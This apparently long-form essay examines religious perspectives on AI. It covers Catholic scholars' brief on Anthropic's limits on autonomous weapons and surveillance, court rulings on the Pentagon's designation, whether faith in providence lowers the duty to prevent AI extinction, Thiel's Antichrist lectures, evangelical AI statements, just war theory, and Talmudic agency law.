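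4. A weapon that selects and attacks targets without meaningful human oversight acts without any such judgement.
5. It therefore fails the conditions by definition, however reliable it is.

Anthropic never went as far as the scholars. Amodei's objection would no longer apply once Claude became reliable enough, while the scholars acknowledge that theirs still would. They do support his point that Claude is not yet reliable enough, and contrast Claude with Waymo's self-driving cars, which they say Waymo expects to be at least ten times safer than human drivers.

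The argument depends almost entirely on its second step. A critic could say that a commander who studies the valley, the weapon and the likely traffic has already made a particular judgement before he launches the drone. The scholars would presumably answer that he has judged a plan and not an attack, since he doesn't know which truck the drone will find. That distinction is fair, but it would also call into question a good deal of ordinary artillery fire. The brief's timing was also unlucky, because in May, about two months after it was filed, Leo published his encyclical and called just war theory outdated.

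The scholars also object that autonomous weapons obscure who is responsible, speed up war until people may have no chance to intervene, and bypass the careful judgement that decisions about life and death need. The first objection is essentially the responsibility gap. The scholars say all three go beyond "distinctively Catholic thought" and are less authoritative for them than the just war argument.

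The scholars argue against mass surveillance on the grounds that people communicate privately for the sake of their relationships, which are closely connected to human dignity. A government that collects private messages for some other purpose treats people as objects and their relationships as sources of data. The scholars grant that privacy isn't an absolute right, but they also appeal to subsidiarity, because mass surveillance moves the power to judge people from communities that know them to a remote central authority.

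A secular brief could have made essentially the same arguments. Michael Walzer defended the rules on proportionality and civilians in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) without relying on God, and any American who favours states' rights could object to federal surveillance. The scholars themselves say that many other traditions share their view of dignity. But secular lawyers couldn't have treated Church teaching as authoritative, as the scholars do when they quote the *Catechism* and cite Vatican statements against autonomous weapons from 2013 onwards. Such authority gives a Catholic a reason to agree, but judges deciding what an American statute means can't rely on it. At most, it shows them that Anthropic's limits belong to an old and recognisable moral position.

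The scholars argue that autonomous weapons are wrong and that Anthropic was right to refuse. To connect the two claims, they need a premise about when it is wrong to provide the means for someone else's wrongdoing. Oddly, they never mention cooperation with wrongdoing, the part of their tradition that deals most directly with suppliers.

Under Liguori's distinctions, Anthropic's help would be proximate if Claude chose the targets, and the possible harm would be very grave, so the company would need an excellent reason to sell. The clause in the contract shows that Anthropic doesn't share the forbidden purpose, but a clause that nobody can enforce does little to reduce what Claude contributes. The best argument for selling is that other companies would provide the same service, which makes Anthropic's help less necessary. Theologians give this argument some weight, but it has never been enough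 to excuse formal cooperation.

A secular lawyer could adapt this argument, but American law sometimes treats the religious version differently. In 2014 the Supreme Court excused Hobby Lobby, a chain of craft shops, from paying for certain contraceptives because its Christian owners believed that paying would make them complicit in wrongdoing. The owners relied on a statute that protects religious exercise. An AI company with devout owners might have tried such a claim, whereas Anthropic's objection was not religious. The claim would probably have failed, because refusing to pay for something is easier to defend than insisting on the terms of a military contract.

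### Two courts and two answers

The D.C. Circuit accepted the scholars' brief on 8 April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the same day refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The other court, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, ruled first. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. She pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security only days before he called it a danger. She also found it undisputed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model the department had already deployed.

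Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* that the government planned to appeal. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief for the department in Washington, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin had paid too little attention to the uncertainty an army faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. His worry is reasonable, but it is a better reason for choosing another supplier than for banning the company's business with every military contractor.

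On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled the other way, two to one, on a separate designation under a 2018 law that defines risk more broadly. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained" models shutting down during a military operation. Anthropic said it has no back door into Claude and no remote kill switch. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department can't keep using an old one indefinitely.

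The majority said it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges could therefore have agreed with everything the Catholic scholars wrote about conscience and still ruled against the company. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant to stop deliberate subversion, not a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes.

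On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) judged a rehearing likely because the full court had overturned similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

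## Does belief in providence weaken the duty to prevent catastrophe?

Someone who believes that God governs history has an apparent reason to worry less about human extinction than an atheist does. God could stop a machine from killing everyone, and if he loves human beings, he seems likely to do so. A church that accepted this argument might leave AI safety to God and spend its money on the sick instead.

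Belief in providence weakens the duty to prevent catastrophe only if God will prevent extinction whatever people do. A farmer may trust God for a harvest and still have to sow, because he expects God to provide it through the seed. Christian accounts of providence differ over how much God determines and how much he knows in advance, so they might also differ over whether human effort matters.

### Four accounts of providence

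On the strictest account of providence, which is close to what John Calvin taught, God determines every event, including every human choice. God has therefore decreed whether AI will destroy humanity, and trying to prevent it can seem pointless. The same reasoning appears in an ancient puzzle called the lazy argument, in which a patient who is fated to recover will do so whether or not he calls a doctor. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus answered that the patient may be fated to recover by calling one. Calvin reasoned similarly that God, who set the length of each person's life, also gave people the foresight to protect it. A determinist can therefore believe that God has decreed humanity's survival through engineers who test their models properly, but she can't be sure of this because nobody can know what God has decreed.

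Thomas Aquinas held that God works through created causes, which have real powers of their own. When an engineer shuts down a dangerous system, the whole result comes from both God and the engineer, rather than half from each, because God gives her existence and her power to act at every moment. People who wait for God to act in their place have misunderstood how he usually acts. Aquinas did think that God's plan can't fail. He believed that God has fixed the number of people he will save, and that history will continue until that number is complete. This guarantees that history won't end prematurely, but nobody knows the number, and God might complete it this year.

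The Spanish Jesuit Luis de Molina, writing in 1588, wanted to leave more room for freedom. In his account God knows, before creating anything, what every possible person would freely do in every possible situation, and he plans by choosing which people and situations to create. Suppose he knows that a certain researcher would persuade her company to cancel a training run if she saw a worrying test result. He can secure the cancellation by creating a world in which she sees it, and she still acts freely. But God doesn't decide what people would freely do. Perhaps in every history that includes very powerful AI, somebody would freely release a system that kills everyone. God could then prevent extinction only by a miracle, or by creating a world without such AI. (Critics of Molina ask what could make it true that a person would freely have done something in a situation that never arose.)

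Open theists, such as Clark Pinnock and William Hasker, think that even God doesn't know for certain what free people will choose, because there is nothing yet to know. On this view, extinction through AI is a danger to God's plans as well as to humanity, but God may still be able to prevent it. William James compared God to a chess master who can't foresee a beginner's moves but knows he can win whatever the beginner plays. An open theist who expects God to step in at the last moment could be as complacent as any determinist, though the wars and murders that God has not stopped should make her cautious about expecting a rescue.

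None of these accounts includes a promise that humanity will survive. A determinist may believe that God has decreed humanity's extinction, and an open theist may be sure that God will prevent it. In all four accounts, God can achieve what he wants through what people do, so even a believer who knew that humanity would survive couldn't infer that it would survive without her help. To justify doing nothing, she would need a promise from God that doesn't depend on human conduct.

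### Riedener's case against self-caused extinction

If God might allow extinction, believers need to know how wrong it would be to cause it. In *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, the philosopher Stefan Riedener (2021) gives three reasons, all based on Aquinas, for considering it a very grave wrong. He concentrates on cases in which people wipe themselves out before some other intelligence has replaced them. Effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can with their money and time, had already concluded that preventing extinction is extremely important, mostly by counting the future lives at stake, but Riedener's reasons don't depend on how many there are.

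The natural law argument begins with Aquinas's view that people can learn God's plan for them from what they naturally seek. They seek to stay alive, to have and raise children, and to know the truth about God. Aquinas allowed some people to remain celibate because he thought the duty to have children falls on humanity as a whole. But if humanity destroyed itself, the whole species would fail in that duty and lose every other kind of flourishing on earth, with no chance to try again, which Riedener calls a total moral failure.

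His appeal to humility concerns pride, which Aquinas considered the worst of sins. Proud people reach for powers that belong to God, including the power to decide who lives and who dies. If humanity died out because of a technology it couldn't control, it would have overestimated its mastery. Its extinction would also amount to a decision about life and death, since it could prevent a hundred million billion future lives.

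Riedener also appeals to the value of humanity. For Aquinas, human beings are the only bodily creatures that can know God, and this ability is what makes them like him. A utilitarian would see only a difference of degree between a world of flourishing societies and a world containing one contented lizard, but Aquinas would see a difference in kind, because nothing in the lizard's world could know God. Riedener thinks Christians can accept all three reasons without sharing Aquinas's stricter views on sex, suicide or animals.

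The reasons are not equally strong. Aquinas believed that people reach their final end by seeing God after death, and extinction wouldn't take that away from anyone who had already lived. Riedener limits his claim to life on earth, which is fair but means the failure would be only partial. A believer can also use the appeal to humility against him, arguing that only a proud person imagines human beings could end a history that God began. Riedener could answer that it is also proud to think oneself indestructible, as he says of people who assume that no asteroid could wipe out humanity.

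AI complicates the argument about value. A system that killed everyone and then kept learning and building might count as a replacement for humanity, and Riedener leaves such cases open. The arguments from natural law and humility would still apply, since people would have ended their own species through overconfidence. But if the machine could know God, the universe would still contain the kind of bodily creature Aquinas valued most. A theologian who denies that such a machine could replace humanity needs a reason to think that no machine could know God, or that God's love for human beings makes them irreplaceable.

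Riedener says that similar arguments don't require Christianity. Someone who doesn't believe in God can still believe that people should fulfil their role and accept its limits, and that humanity has a special value. So he gives Christians a reason from their own tradition to accept a conclusion that many atheists already hold.

### God's protection, good intentions and distance

Riedener then answers three excuses for doing nothing. The most obvious is that God won't let extinction happen. Riedener compares extinction with road accidents: Christians may believe that every accident accords with God's will, and may find comfort in that, but they still have to stop at red lights and check their brakes as carefully as anyone else. He also doubts that the Bible promises survival. After the flood, God promises never again to destroy all life by a flood, which doesn't rule out other means. The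 Book of Revelation describes nations gathering for war shortly before earth and heaven disappear. Riedener argues that if God has permitted all the misery in history, he could permit extinction too.

The comparison with road safety is weaker than it seems. Accident statistics already reflect whatever God does to protect drivers, so a Christian has no reason to adjust them. No such statistics can exist for human extinction, because nobody would be left to compile them. A believer could therefore consistently think that secular estimates of extinction risk are too high because they leave out God's protection. Riedener calls such partial trust in God unstable, and thinks that if God exists, we should be either fully cautious or not cautious at all. But people often trust partially, as when a parent watches her child a little less closely at a pool with a good lifeguard.

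Another excuse is that nobody would intend human extinction, so the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Aquinas, might permit the risk. Riedener replies that good intentions don't excuse carelessness. A professor who speeds through a pedestrian crossing to get to a faculty meeting doesn't intend to hit anyone, but he has no right to take the risk. The doctrine also requires that the good be in proportion to the harm, and that there be no safer way to achieve it. An AI company could easily have good intentions and still fail these requirements, for example if it could get nearly all the same medical benefits by developing its models more cautiously.

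Riedener has to correct Aquinas's view that a bad consequence doesn't make an action worse if it follows only rarely and by accident. That view might excuse a company that believed it had a five per cent chance of killing everyone. Riedener argues that throwing stones off a cliff is wrong even if they would kill a passer-by only five times in a hundred.

Last, Riedener rejects the excuse that extinction isn't imminent while the poor need help today. Aquinas tells Christians to favour those close to them in works of charity, but Riedener classes preventing self-caused extinction with the duty not to kill, which doesn't weaken with distance in time. Someone who plants a bomb does wrong whether it explodes in a month or in a thousand years, and can't make up for it by giving to a hospital. The duty also forbids Christians to murder a scientist to reduce the risk, though they may fund research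 and campaign for treaties.

This reply works well for people who build dangerous systems, but it is less clear why it should apply to a pensioner in Leeds who has never trained a model. Riedener mostly asks what humanity as a whole ought to do and leaves aside what each person owes. For the pensioner, a donation to AI safety looks like charity after all, and he may reasonably choose to give the money to the hospital instead.

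### A priest and his critic

Peter Wyg, a Catholic priest with a background in electronic engineering, thinks humanity's power to destroy itself should change theology. He explained why in *A theologian's response to anthropogenic existential risk* (2022), an Effective Altruism Forum post that included his article *Called to Share the Father’s Love for Humanity’s Future*.

Wyg argues that before nuclear weapons, believers could presume that humanity would last until God ended history, because people had no means of destroying themselves. He thinks believers can no longer presume this. He follows the theologian Christopher Hays and colleagues, who argue that the date of Christ's return depends partly on what people do. Some early Christians held similar views. Justin Martyr wrote in the second century that God was delaying the destruction of the world because of the Christians in it, and Tertullian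 described Christians praying for such a delay. Wyg compares humanity to a young person with a vocation, who can answer it or squander it. He rejects the idea that people can rely on Christ's return to turn a man-made disaster into the planned end of history.

A commenter who had left the Catholic Church and become an atheist replied that Christians can't believe humanity could die out before Christ returns, because people must still be alive when he does. The commenter cited the creeds, which profess that Christ will come to judge the living and the dead, Paul's statement that some believers will still be alive on that day, and Jesus's promise that the gates of Hades will not prevail against his church.

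Wyg answered that the species is free to fail, just as each person is. God hopes to save everyone, but Christians accept that individuals can refuse him, and people of profound faith still look both ways before crossing a road. The critic thought the comparison failed. Scripture says that not everyone will accept salvation, so theologians have to reconcile that with providence. But scripture also says that Christ will find people alive when he returns, so theologians can't suppose that humanity will die out first. Another commenter argued, much as Chrysippus did, that people can know they will succeed and still have to work for it, and gave the example of being certain of finishing the comment but still having to type it.

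The critic has the stronger argument about the texts, although Augustine allowed that "the living and the dead" might mean the righteous and the wicked. But the promise requires only that some people be alive when Christ returns, and it gives no date. A few thousand survivors would be enough. So would a world of eight billion people on the morning of a catastrophe, if Christ returned that afternoon. Wyg sees no grounds for expecting such a rescue, but the creeds don't exclude it. Even a Christian who fully believes the creeds therefore has no assurance from them that humanity will have a long future, and the secular argument about future lives is about losing that future.

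### How far trust in God lowers the stakes

Riedener imagines a billion-year future in which ten billion people are alive at any time and each lives for a hundred years, which makes 10¹⁷ lives in total. If an AI safety programme would cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, say from 5 to 4.9 per cent, the usual calculation multiplies the number of lives by the change in probability. The programme is then worth 10¹⁷ × 0.001 = 10¹⁴ expected lives.

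Now suppose that the person paying for it is 99 per cent confident that God would prevent extinction anyway. The programme makes a difference only if she is wrong, so she multiplies by the remaining one per cent and gets 10¹² expected lives. That is a hundredth of the original figure, but it is still a trillion. Greater confidence lowers it further:

| Confidence that God would prevent extinction anyway | Expected lives from a 0.1-point cut in risk |
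|---|---|
| 0% | 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) |
| 99% | 10¹² (1 trillion) |
| 99.9999% | 10⁸ (100 million) |
| 100% | 0 |

The programme's value falls to zero only if she is completely certain, because any doubt leaves a fraction of an enormous number. It would be worth less than a single life only if her doubt fell below one in a hundred trillion.

Even Christians who say their faith is certain can trust that God keeps his promises without being sure that he has promised to prevent extinction regardless of what people do. Belief in that particular promise depends on how someone interprets a few passages of scripture, and Wyg, who presumably shares their faith in God's promises, interprets those passages differently.

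The calculation also proves too much, because the programme would still be worth 100,000 lives if she saw only one chance in a billion that God would not step in. Many philosophers distrust any method that lets tiny probabilities of huge outcomes outweigh everything else. A Christian might add that one person's eternal life is worth more than any number of earthly lives, so a missionary who saves a single soul does more good than the safety programme. Wyg could reply that extinction would prevent the existence of the trillions of descendants he hopes for, who could also come to know God.

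### Relying on a rescue

The duty not to endanger people doesn't weaken in proportion to someone's trust in a rescuer. Suppose a man fires a rifle down a crowded street because he is 99 per cent sure that his friend will knock the barrel upwards in time. His confidence doesn't excuse the shot or make it only a hundredth as wrong. In the same way, directors who release a dangerous AI system break a duty of care even if they trust God to intervene. This duty doesn't depend on how many people would live in the future either. A company may not gamble with the lives of everyone on earth, whether or not a hundred million billion people would have come after them.

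Probability still matters to such duties, since every car journey puts somebody at risk and most are permissible. If the directors could count God's help as a safety measure, enough faith might bring the risk within acceptable limits. Christian tradition has its own reason for refusing to count it. In the Gospels, the devil takes Jesus to the top of the temple and dares him to jump, quoting a psalm in which God promises that angels will catch the faithful. Jesus doesn't dispute the promise, but answers that people must not put God to the test. Aquinas accordingly treats it as a sin to take a needless risk and rely on God for rescue.

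This is a better reply to the complacent believer than the arithmetic, because it applies even to someone who is certain that God would step in. An atheist can condemn the man with the rifle without it, but would find it harder to explain why someone certain of rescue should still not jump.

### Disasters that leave survivors

Even if God guarantees that humanity will not go extinct, most disasters remain possible. God did not prevent either world war or the Black Death, which killed at least a third of the people in Europe. A virus designed with the help of AI could kill four billion people and leave as many alive for Christ's return. A few people might also use AI to make themselves permanent dictators, which would be an existential catastrophe on the usual definition but compatible with the creeds.

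A believer who is certain that humanity won't die out therefore has the same reason as an atheist to prevent these disasters. Cutting the risk of the pandemic by 0.1 percentage points would save four million lives in expectation, and the promise that people will be alive when Christ returns gives her no reason to lower that figure. She might spend less than the atheist on preventing dangers that threaten only extinction. But most precautions, such as testing models before release and keeping them from terrorists, also protect against smaller disasters.

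### What surveys have found

Believers can be complacent about catastrophe even if Pope Leo teaches that hope demands action. Most of the evidence on whether they are complacent is about climate change. Torres (2017) cites a 2016 survey in which 11 per cent of Americans said there was no need to worry about climate change because the apocalypse was imminent. *End-Times Theology, the Shadow of the Future, and Public Resistance* (Barker and Bearce, 2013) found that Americans who believed in the end times were less likely than others to support policies against global warming. In its analysis, believing in Christ's return reduced by more than 12 per cent the probability of strongly agreeing that the government should act.

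Religion Dispatches' *Does End Time Belief Really Cause Climate Change Apathy?* criticises the question behind that figure. People had to respond to a single statement that combined four claims: that global warming is a problem, that it requires government action, that the action must be immediate, and that it would prevent catastrophe. Someone who distrusts the government might reject the statement without being indifferent to the future. The article draws on 14 months of interviews with conservative Christians, most of whom denied that the end times justified inaction. They pointed out that they had bank accounts and sent their children to college. The clearest exception was a Pentecostal church whose pastor preached that the end was near. One member said it was sad about the polar bears, but the world was ending "like it's supposed to". Some Christians in the study also appealed to humility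 in opposing climate policy, saying it was arrogant to think that people could control the climate when God does.

Pew Research Center surveyed 10,156 American adults in April 2022 for *How Religion Intersects With Americans’ Views on the Environment*. Among those who thought humanity was living in the end times, 51 per cent called climate change an extremely or very serious problem, compared with 62 per cent of those who didn't. The figure was 40 per cent among people who also expected the world to deteriorate until Jesus returned. Among evangelical Protestants, 29 per cent said climate change was not a serious problem because God controls the climate.

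Politics mattered much more than religion. Among evangelicals, 78 per cent of Democrats but 17 per cent of Republicans considered climate change extremely or very serious. When Pew held party and demographic factors constant, evangelicals were 5 points less likely than people without a religion to think so, while Republicans were 54 points less likely than Democrats. Pew did not make this adjustment when it compared people by belief in the end times, so politics may also explain part of that 11-point gap (51 versus 62 per cent).

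In a more recent survey, *End of world beliefs are common*, Billet, White and colleagues (2026) asked 1,409 Americans, including Catholics, Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people, how soon the world would end, whether humans or God would end it, how much control they themselves had over this, and whether the end would be good or bad. Each participant then answered questions about one of five kinds of risk, chosen at random. One kind was technological, with AI among the examples.

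According to Petrova's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (2026), people who believed that a divine force would cause the end were less willing to support extreme action against the risk they read about. But those who thought the end was near considered the risks more severe and were more willing to support such action. Many evangelicals hold both beliefs, which pull in opposite directions. Oddly, people who expected the end to be a good thing were also more supportive of extreme action. (End-times belief can even make prevention itself look sinister, as it does to the investor Peter Thiel, who associates the Antichrist with demands for global control of technology.)

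StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) reports that the extreme actions included spending a tenth of America's GDP on the problem, imposing martial law and overthrowing the government. A person can refuse to support martial law and still want AI companies to test their models. Only about a fifth of the participants answered questions about technology, so the overall pattern may not hold for AI in particular. A survey like this also cannot show that belief in divine control causes the reluctance.

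The direct evidence on AI doesn't suggest that faith lowers concern. Barna Group's *Christians View AI as a Gift—and a Threat* reports on a November 2025 survey of 1,514 American adults. Among practising Christians, 57 per cent called AI a threat, the same as the national figure. In a survey of 442 Protestant pastors a month later, 72 per cent said the same. Barna didn't ask about extinction, so some respondents may have been thinking of jobs or chatbot-written sermons.

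Unbelievers don't necessarily act on the enormous numbers either. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 568 Americans. They taught about half the participants to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do, and told them to apply the method to extinction. Compared with problems such as healthcare and education, extinction was no higher a priority for this group than for the untrained group. Wyg thinks faith could motivate Christians where theories about the value of the future fall short, by teaching them to love their descendants as parents can love a child who doesn't yet exist. Psychologists could test that with a similar experiment.

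## Do religious traditions agree about autonomous AI?

Between May 2025 and July 2026, a group of American Christians appealed to their faith to support winning the AI race, another American Christian used the Bible to warn against global rules on technology, and Pope Leo used it to argue for slowing AI down. A sceptic could conclude that religious sources support any answer, and that believers choose their politics first and then look for verses to support them. If so, religious frameworks couldn't guide anyone, because they wouldn't favour some answers over others.

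Disagreement alone doesn't prove the charge. Two doctors who both want to save a patient may disagree about whether a drug works, but that doesn't make medical ethics empty. Christians who share a doctrine can likewise disagree about facts, such as how quickly China is catching up, or about which governments and companies to trust. The charge is more serious when people find opposite instructions in the same text.

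### Thiel on the Antichrist

In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is a final enemy who will deceive the world shortly before Christ returns. Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, gave four private lectures about him in San Francisco in September 2025 and repeated them near the Vatican in March 2026. He and Sam Wolfe have also written two essays on the subject, the second of which, "The Pope and the Antichrist", appeared in First Things (2026). The argument runs roughly as follows:

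1. Christians have a duty to watch for signs of the Antichrist.
2. He would want to rule everyone, so he would need a world state.
3. People wouldn't accept a world state from an obvious villain, but they might accept it from a kindly administrator who promised to protect them from nuclear war, climate change and AI.
4. Treaties, shared regulations and moratoriums on AI would give him the institutions he needed.
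5. People who campaign for such things are therefore helping him, whatever they intend.

*Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Thiel calls these campaigners "legionnaires". His examples include the climate activist Greta Thunberg and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, and he has reportedly extended the argument to Leo.

The Bible supports some of these steps much better than others. The word "antichrist" occurs only in the letters of John, where it describes people who deny Christ and has nothing to do with government. The world ruler comes from Revelation 13, in which a beast has authority over every nation and nobody can buy or sell without its mark. For the third step, Thiel and Wolfe cite Paul's warning that destruction will come when people talk of "peace and safety". No biblical text supports the fourth step, which is a prediction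 about politics. A company that could watch every purchase and cut off anyone it chose would fit Revelation 13 at least as well as an AI treaty does.

Paul also mentions an unnamed power that holds back the "man of lawlessness". Theologians call it the katechon, Greek for "restrainer", and some early Christians thought it was the Roman Empire. A reader could as easily identify an AI regulator with the katechon as with the Antichrist. In *Corrupting the Katechon*, the theologian Douglas Farrow criticises Thiel's treatment of the idea and rejects his claim that nobody else is discussing the Antichrist. The Appia Institute's *Thiel, Pope Benedict, and the Fate of U.S. Catholicism* (2026) objects that Thiel misunderstands Benedict XVI, whom he quotes in support.

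Thiel's favourite literary source, a 1900 story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, is also awkward for him. In the story, the Antichrist is a humanitarian who wins over most Christians by giving each church what it has always wanted. An old monk exposes him by asking what he believes about Christ, and he can't answer. Pope Leo could easily answer that question, so by Solovyov's test his support for AI regulation doesn't make him a servant of the Antichrist.

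Leo and Thiel disagree less about doctrine than about who is likely to abuse power. According to *‘AI needs to be disarmed’*, *Magnifica Humanitas* defines disarming AI as preventing technology "from dominating humanity". Leo mainly fears domination by private companies, while Thiel fears domination by a world government. Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel’s antichrists, Pope Leo, and the new arms race* reports that Thiel argued in July 2026 that Leo's calls for regulation would slow American companies and help China, a claim that people can assess without relying on the Book of Revelation.

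Thiel treats the theology mainly as a source of motivation. Hot Air's *Peter Thiel's Take on the Antichrist Is Interesting* (2025) quotes a recording in which he says that he has rational reasons for opposing a world state, such as high taxes, but that without the Bible "you will never find it scary enough". Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) calls the lectures surprisingly libertarian. An atheist could hold the same position, though probably with less urgency.

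Lichtenberg points out that the people Thiel warns against are the ones who would regulate his investments. Thiel may still be sincere, and self-interest doesn't make an argument wrong. But it is a good reason to examine the fourth step closely, where he has no scripture to rely on.

### Two evangelical statements

In 2019 the Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, published a statement of principles on AI that more than 60 evangelical leaders signed. ERLC's *The Work of Our Hands* reprints the statement's twelve articles. Article 10 subjects the use of AI in war to love of neighbour and just war principles. It requires "human oversight or review" of lethal action and assigns human beings full moral responsibility for whatever the system does.

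This is weaker than Leo's rule that nobody may entrust lethal decisions to a machine. Suppose a drone chooses its own targets while an officer watches and can call it off. The evangelicals could accept this as oversight, whereas Leo would presumably say the officer had already handed over the decision. Both start from the image of God and hold that only people are moral agents, but they differ over what people may delegate, a moral question that Genesis doesn't settle. The evangelicals also think AI may protect noncombatants, and evidence could show whether they are right.

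According to Article 3, responsibility stays with people because God will judge only human beings, both for what they do and for what their tools do. So a commander can't escape God's judgement by saying that the drone chose. This is a clear answer to the responsibility gap for anyone who believes in a last judgement, but it doesn't help a court decide how much blame to assign to each person involved.

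The doctrine of God's sovereignty has a more doubtful effect. The signatories write that Christians must not fear "any technological development" because God rules history and nothing people make can thwart his plan of redemption. They acknowledge risks from AI used without wisdom and expect AI that far surpasses many human abilities, but they don't discuss what to do if such a system escapes control. The doctrine doesn't require this omission, since God could remain sovereign through a disaster that killed most people.

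Other evangelicals were more worried six years later. On 21 May 2025, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez led a letter to President Trump, available as Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025). They support AI tools that cure diseases, but oppose "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". They ask for an advisory council that includes people of faith. But they also write of the AI race, "We must win", and want development to accelerate responsibly.

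Very little in the letter depends on scripture. The signatories say that Trump leads the world "by Divine Providence", and borrow a phrase from the Book of Esther to say that God has put him in office for such a time. This belief leads them to address him respectfully, but it is no reason to think his AI policy is correct, since Christians have generally believed that God also permits bad rulers. They cite AI researchers and executives as evidence of the danger. They also say that virtually all religious traditions warn against a world without work, which is doubtful because Genesis treats hard toil as a punishment and Buddhist monks traditionally live on alms.

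Moore's concern about power is close to Leo's. Moore told AFP that it is perilous when individuals assume "godlike powers, to make decisions for the rest of us" (Business Report, 2025). The letter differs from the encyclical on the AI race, which its signatories want to win. If a rival country built an uncontrollable machine first, they would have to give up either that goal or their objection to building one. An agreement between governments is the obvious way to avoid that choice, but it is the sort of thing Thiel warns against.

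Political loyalties are part of the explanation. According to TIME's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*, Rodriguez spoke at Trump's first inauguration and Moore had advised his first campaign. In Patheos' *AI and Public Theology* (2025), the theologian Ted Peters, who signed the letter, describes the letter's talk of preserving American leadership as at least patriotism and at most nationalism. He thinks it may also express a hope that American dominance would protect everyone else, a political judgement that Christians outside America have no special reason to share.

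### Whether just war theory is "outdated"

In paragraph 192 of the encyclical, Leo calls just war theory "now outdated" because people have used it to justify any kind of war, but he keeps a right to self-defence "in the strictest sense". Word on Fire's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’ and the Just War Theory* describes this as a step away from almost two millennia of Church history, including Augustine, whose order Leo belongs to.

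Catholic Moral Theology disputes this reading. A few paragraphs later, Leo asks for concrete criteria for AI weapons and applies the theory's tests, such as last resort, proportionality and the protection of noncombatants. The Catholic philosopher Edward Feser concludes that Leo rejects only uses of the theory that permit war for purposes other than strict defence. This interpretation fits the encyclical better, because Leo would be unlikely to keep using the criteria if he thought them worthless.

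Some theological disagreement remains about when war is justified. Augustine and Aquinas thought a ruler could go to war to punish wrongdoing as well as to repel an attack. Later teaching is narrower. National Catholic Register's *Can Wars Still Be Just?* quotes the Second Vatican Council's distinction between defending a people and subjugating another nation, and notes that the 1992 Catechism speaks of "legitimate defense". Leo may therefore be completing a change that began decades ago. The change would matter if a state wanted to send drones abroad to stop a massacre. Augustine could approve of this as punishment, while someone who allows only the strictest self-defence would have to explain how protecting strangers counts as self-defence.

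Both readings set the same limits on how an army may fight. It may not target civilians or cause excessive harm, so both would rule out the same indiscriminate weapons. The 2019 evangelicals, who invoke just war principles by name, agree with Leo on this too.

Politics explains much of the attention the sentence received. Leo had said that God is never on the side of those who drop bombs, and America (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson replied by citing just war theory without attending to its principles. Leo had also clashed with the White House over the Iran war, according to Gulf Today's *No AI algorithm can make war morally acceptable, says Pope Leo* (2026). His statement that people abuse the theory is a claim about how politicians behave, and a Catholic can test it against the wars those politicians have defended.

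### Jewish law on agents who do wrong

Jewish legal scholars have long argued about when one person's act counts as another's. A man can appoint an agent to buy land or propose marriage for him, and the agent's act counts as his own. But the rabbis of the Talmud, a collection of legal debate from late antiquity, made an exception for wrongdoing. As Sefaria explains, "There is no agent for a sinful act", so if Reuben sends Simeon to steal, only Simeon is the thief. Simeon is an aware and independent person, and the Talmud adds that he should have obeyed God rather than Reuben.

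The rule that there is no agent for wrongdoing could be misread as excusing a commander who sends a drone to kill, because the drone did the killing and no one can punish it. The Talmud considers a very similar problem about a courtyard, which in Jewish law can acquire property for its owner much as an agent would. If a neighbour's goat wanders in and the courtyard's owner means to keep it, he has stolen it through his courtyard. It would be absurd for the rule to excuse him.

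Two rabbis explain why the rule doesn't protect him. Ravina says it applies only when the law binds the agent too, and the law doesn't bind a courtyard. Rav Sama says it applies only when the agent can choose whether to act, and a courtyard can't choose. The Talmud then gives a case in which their answers differ. A priest, who may not marry a divorced woman, sends an ordinary Israelite to betroth one on his behalf. The messenger can refuse, but the prohibition doesn't apply to him. Ravina would hold the priest liable for the betrothal, and Rav Sama would not.

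| Who or what carries out the wrong | Is the sender liable? (Ravina) | Is the sender liable? (Rav Sama) |
|---|---|---|
| A person whom the law binds and who can refuse | No | No |
| A courtyard | Yes | Yes |
| A person who can refuse but whom this law doesn't bind | Yes | No |
| A weapon that cannot refuse | Yes | Yes |
| A machine that can refuse but has no legal duties | Yes | No |

Today's weapons resemble the courtyard, a comparison also made in Scribe Quarterly (2025), which says that whipping an autonomous car for "murdering" a pedestrian would be as absurd as punishing a courtyard for stealing a goat. Both rabbis' tests make the person who sends such a machine responsible for what it does.

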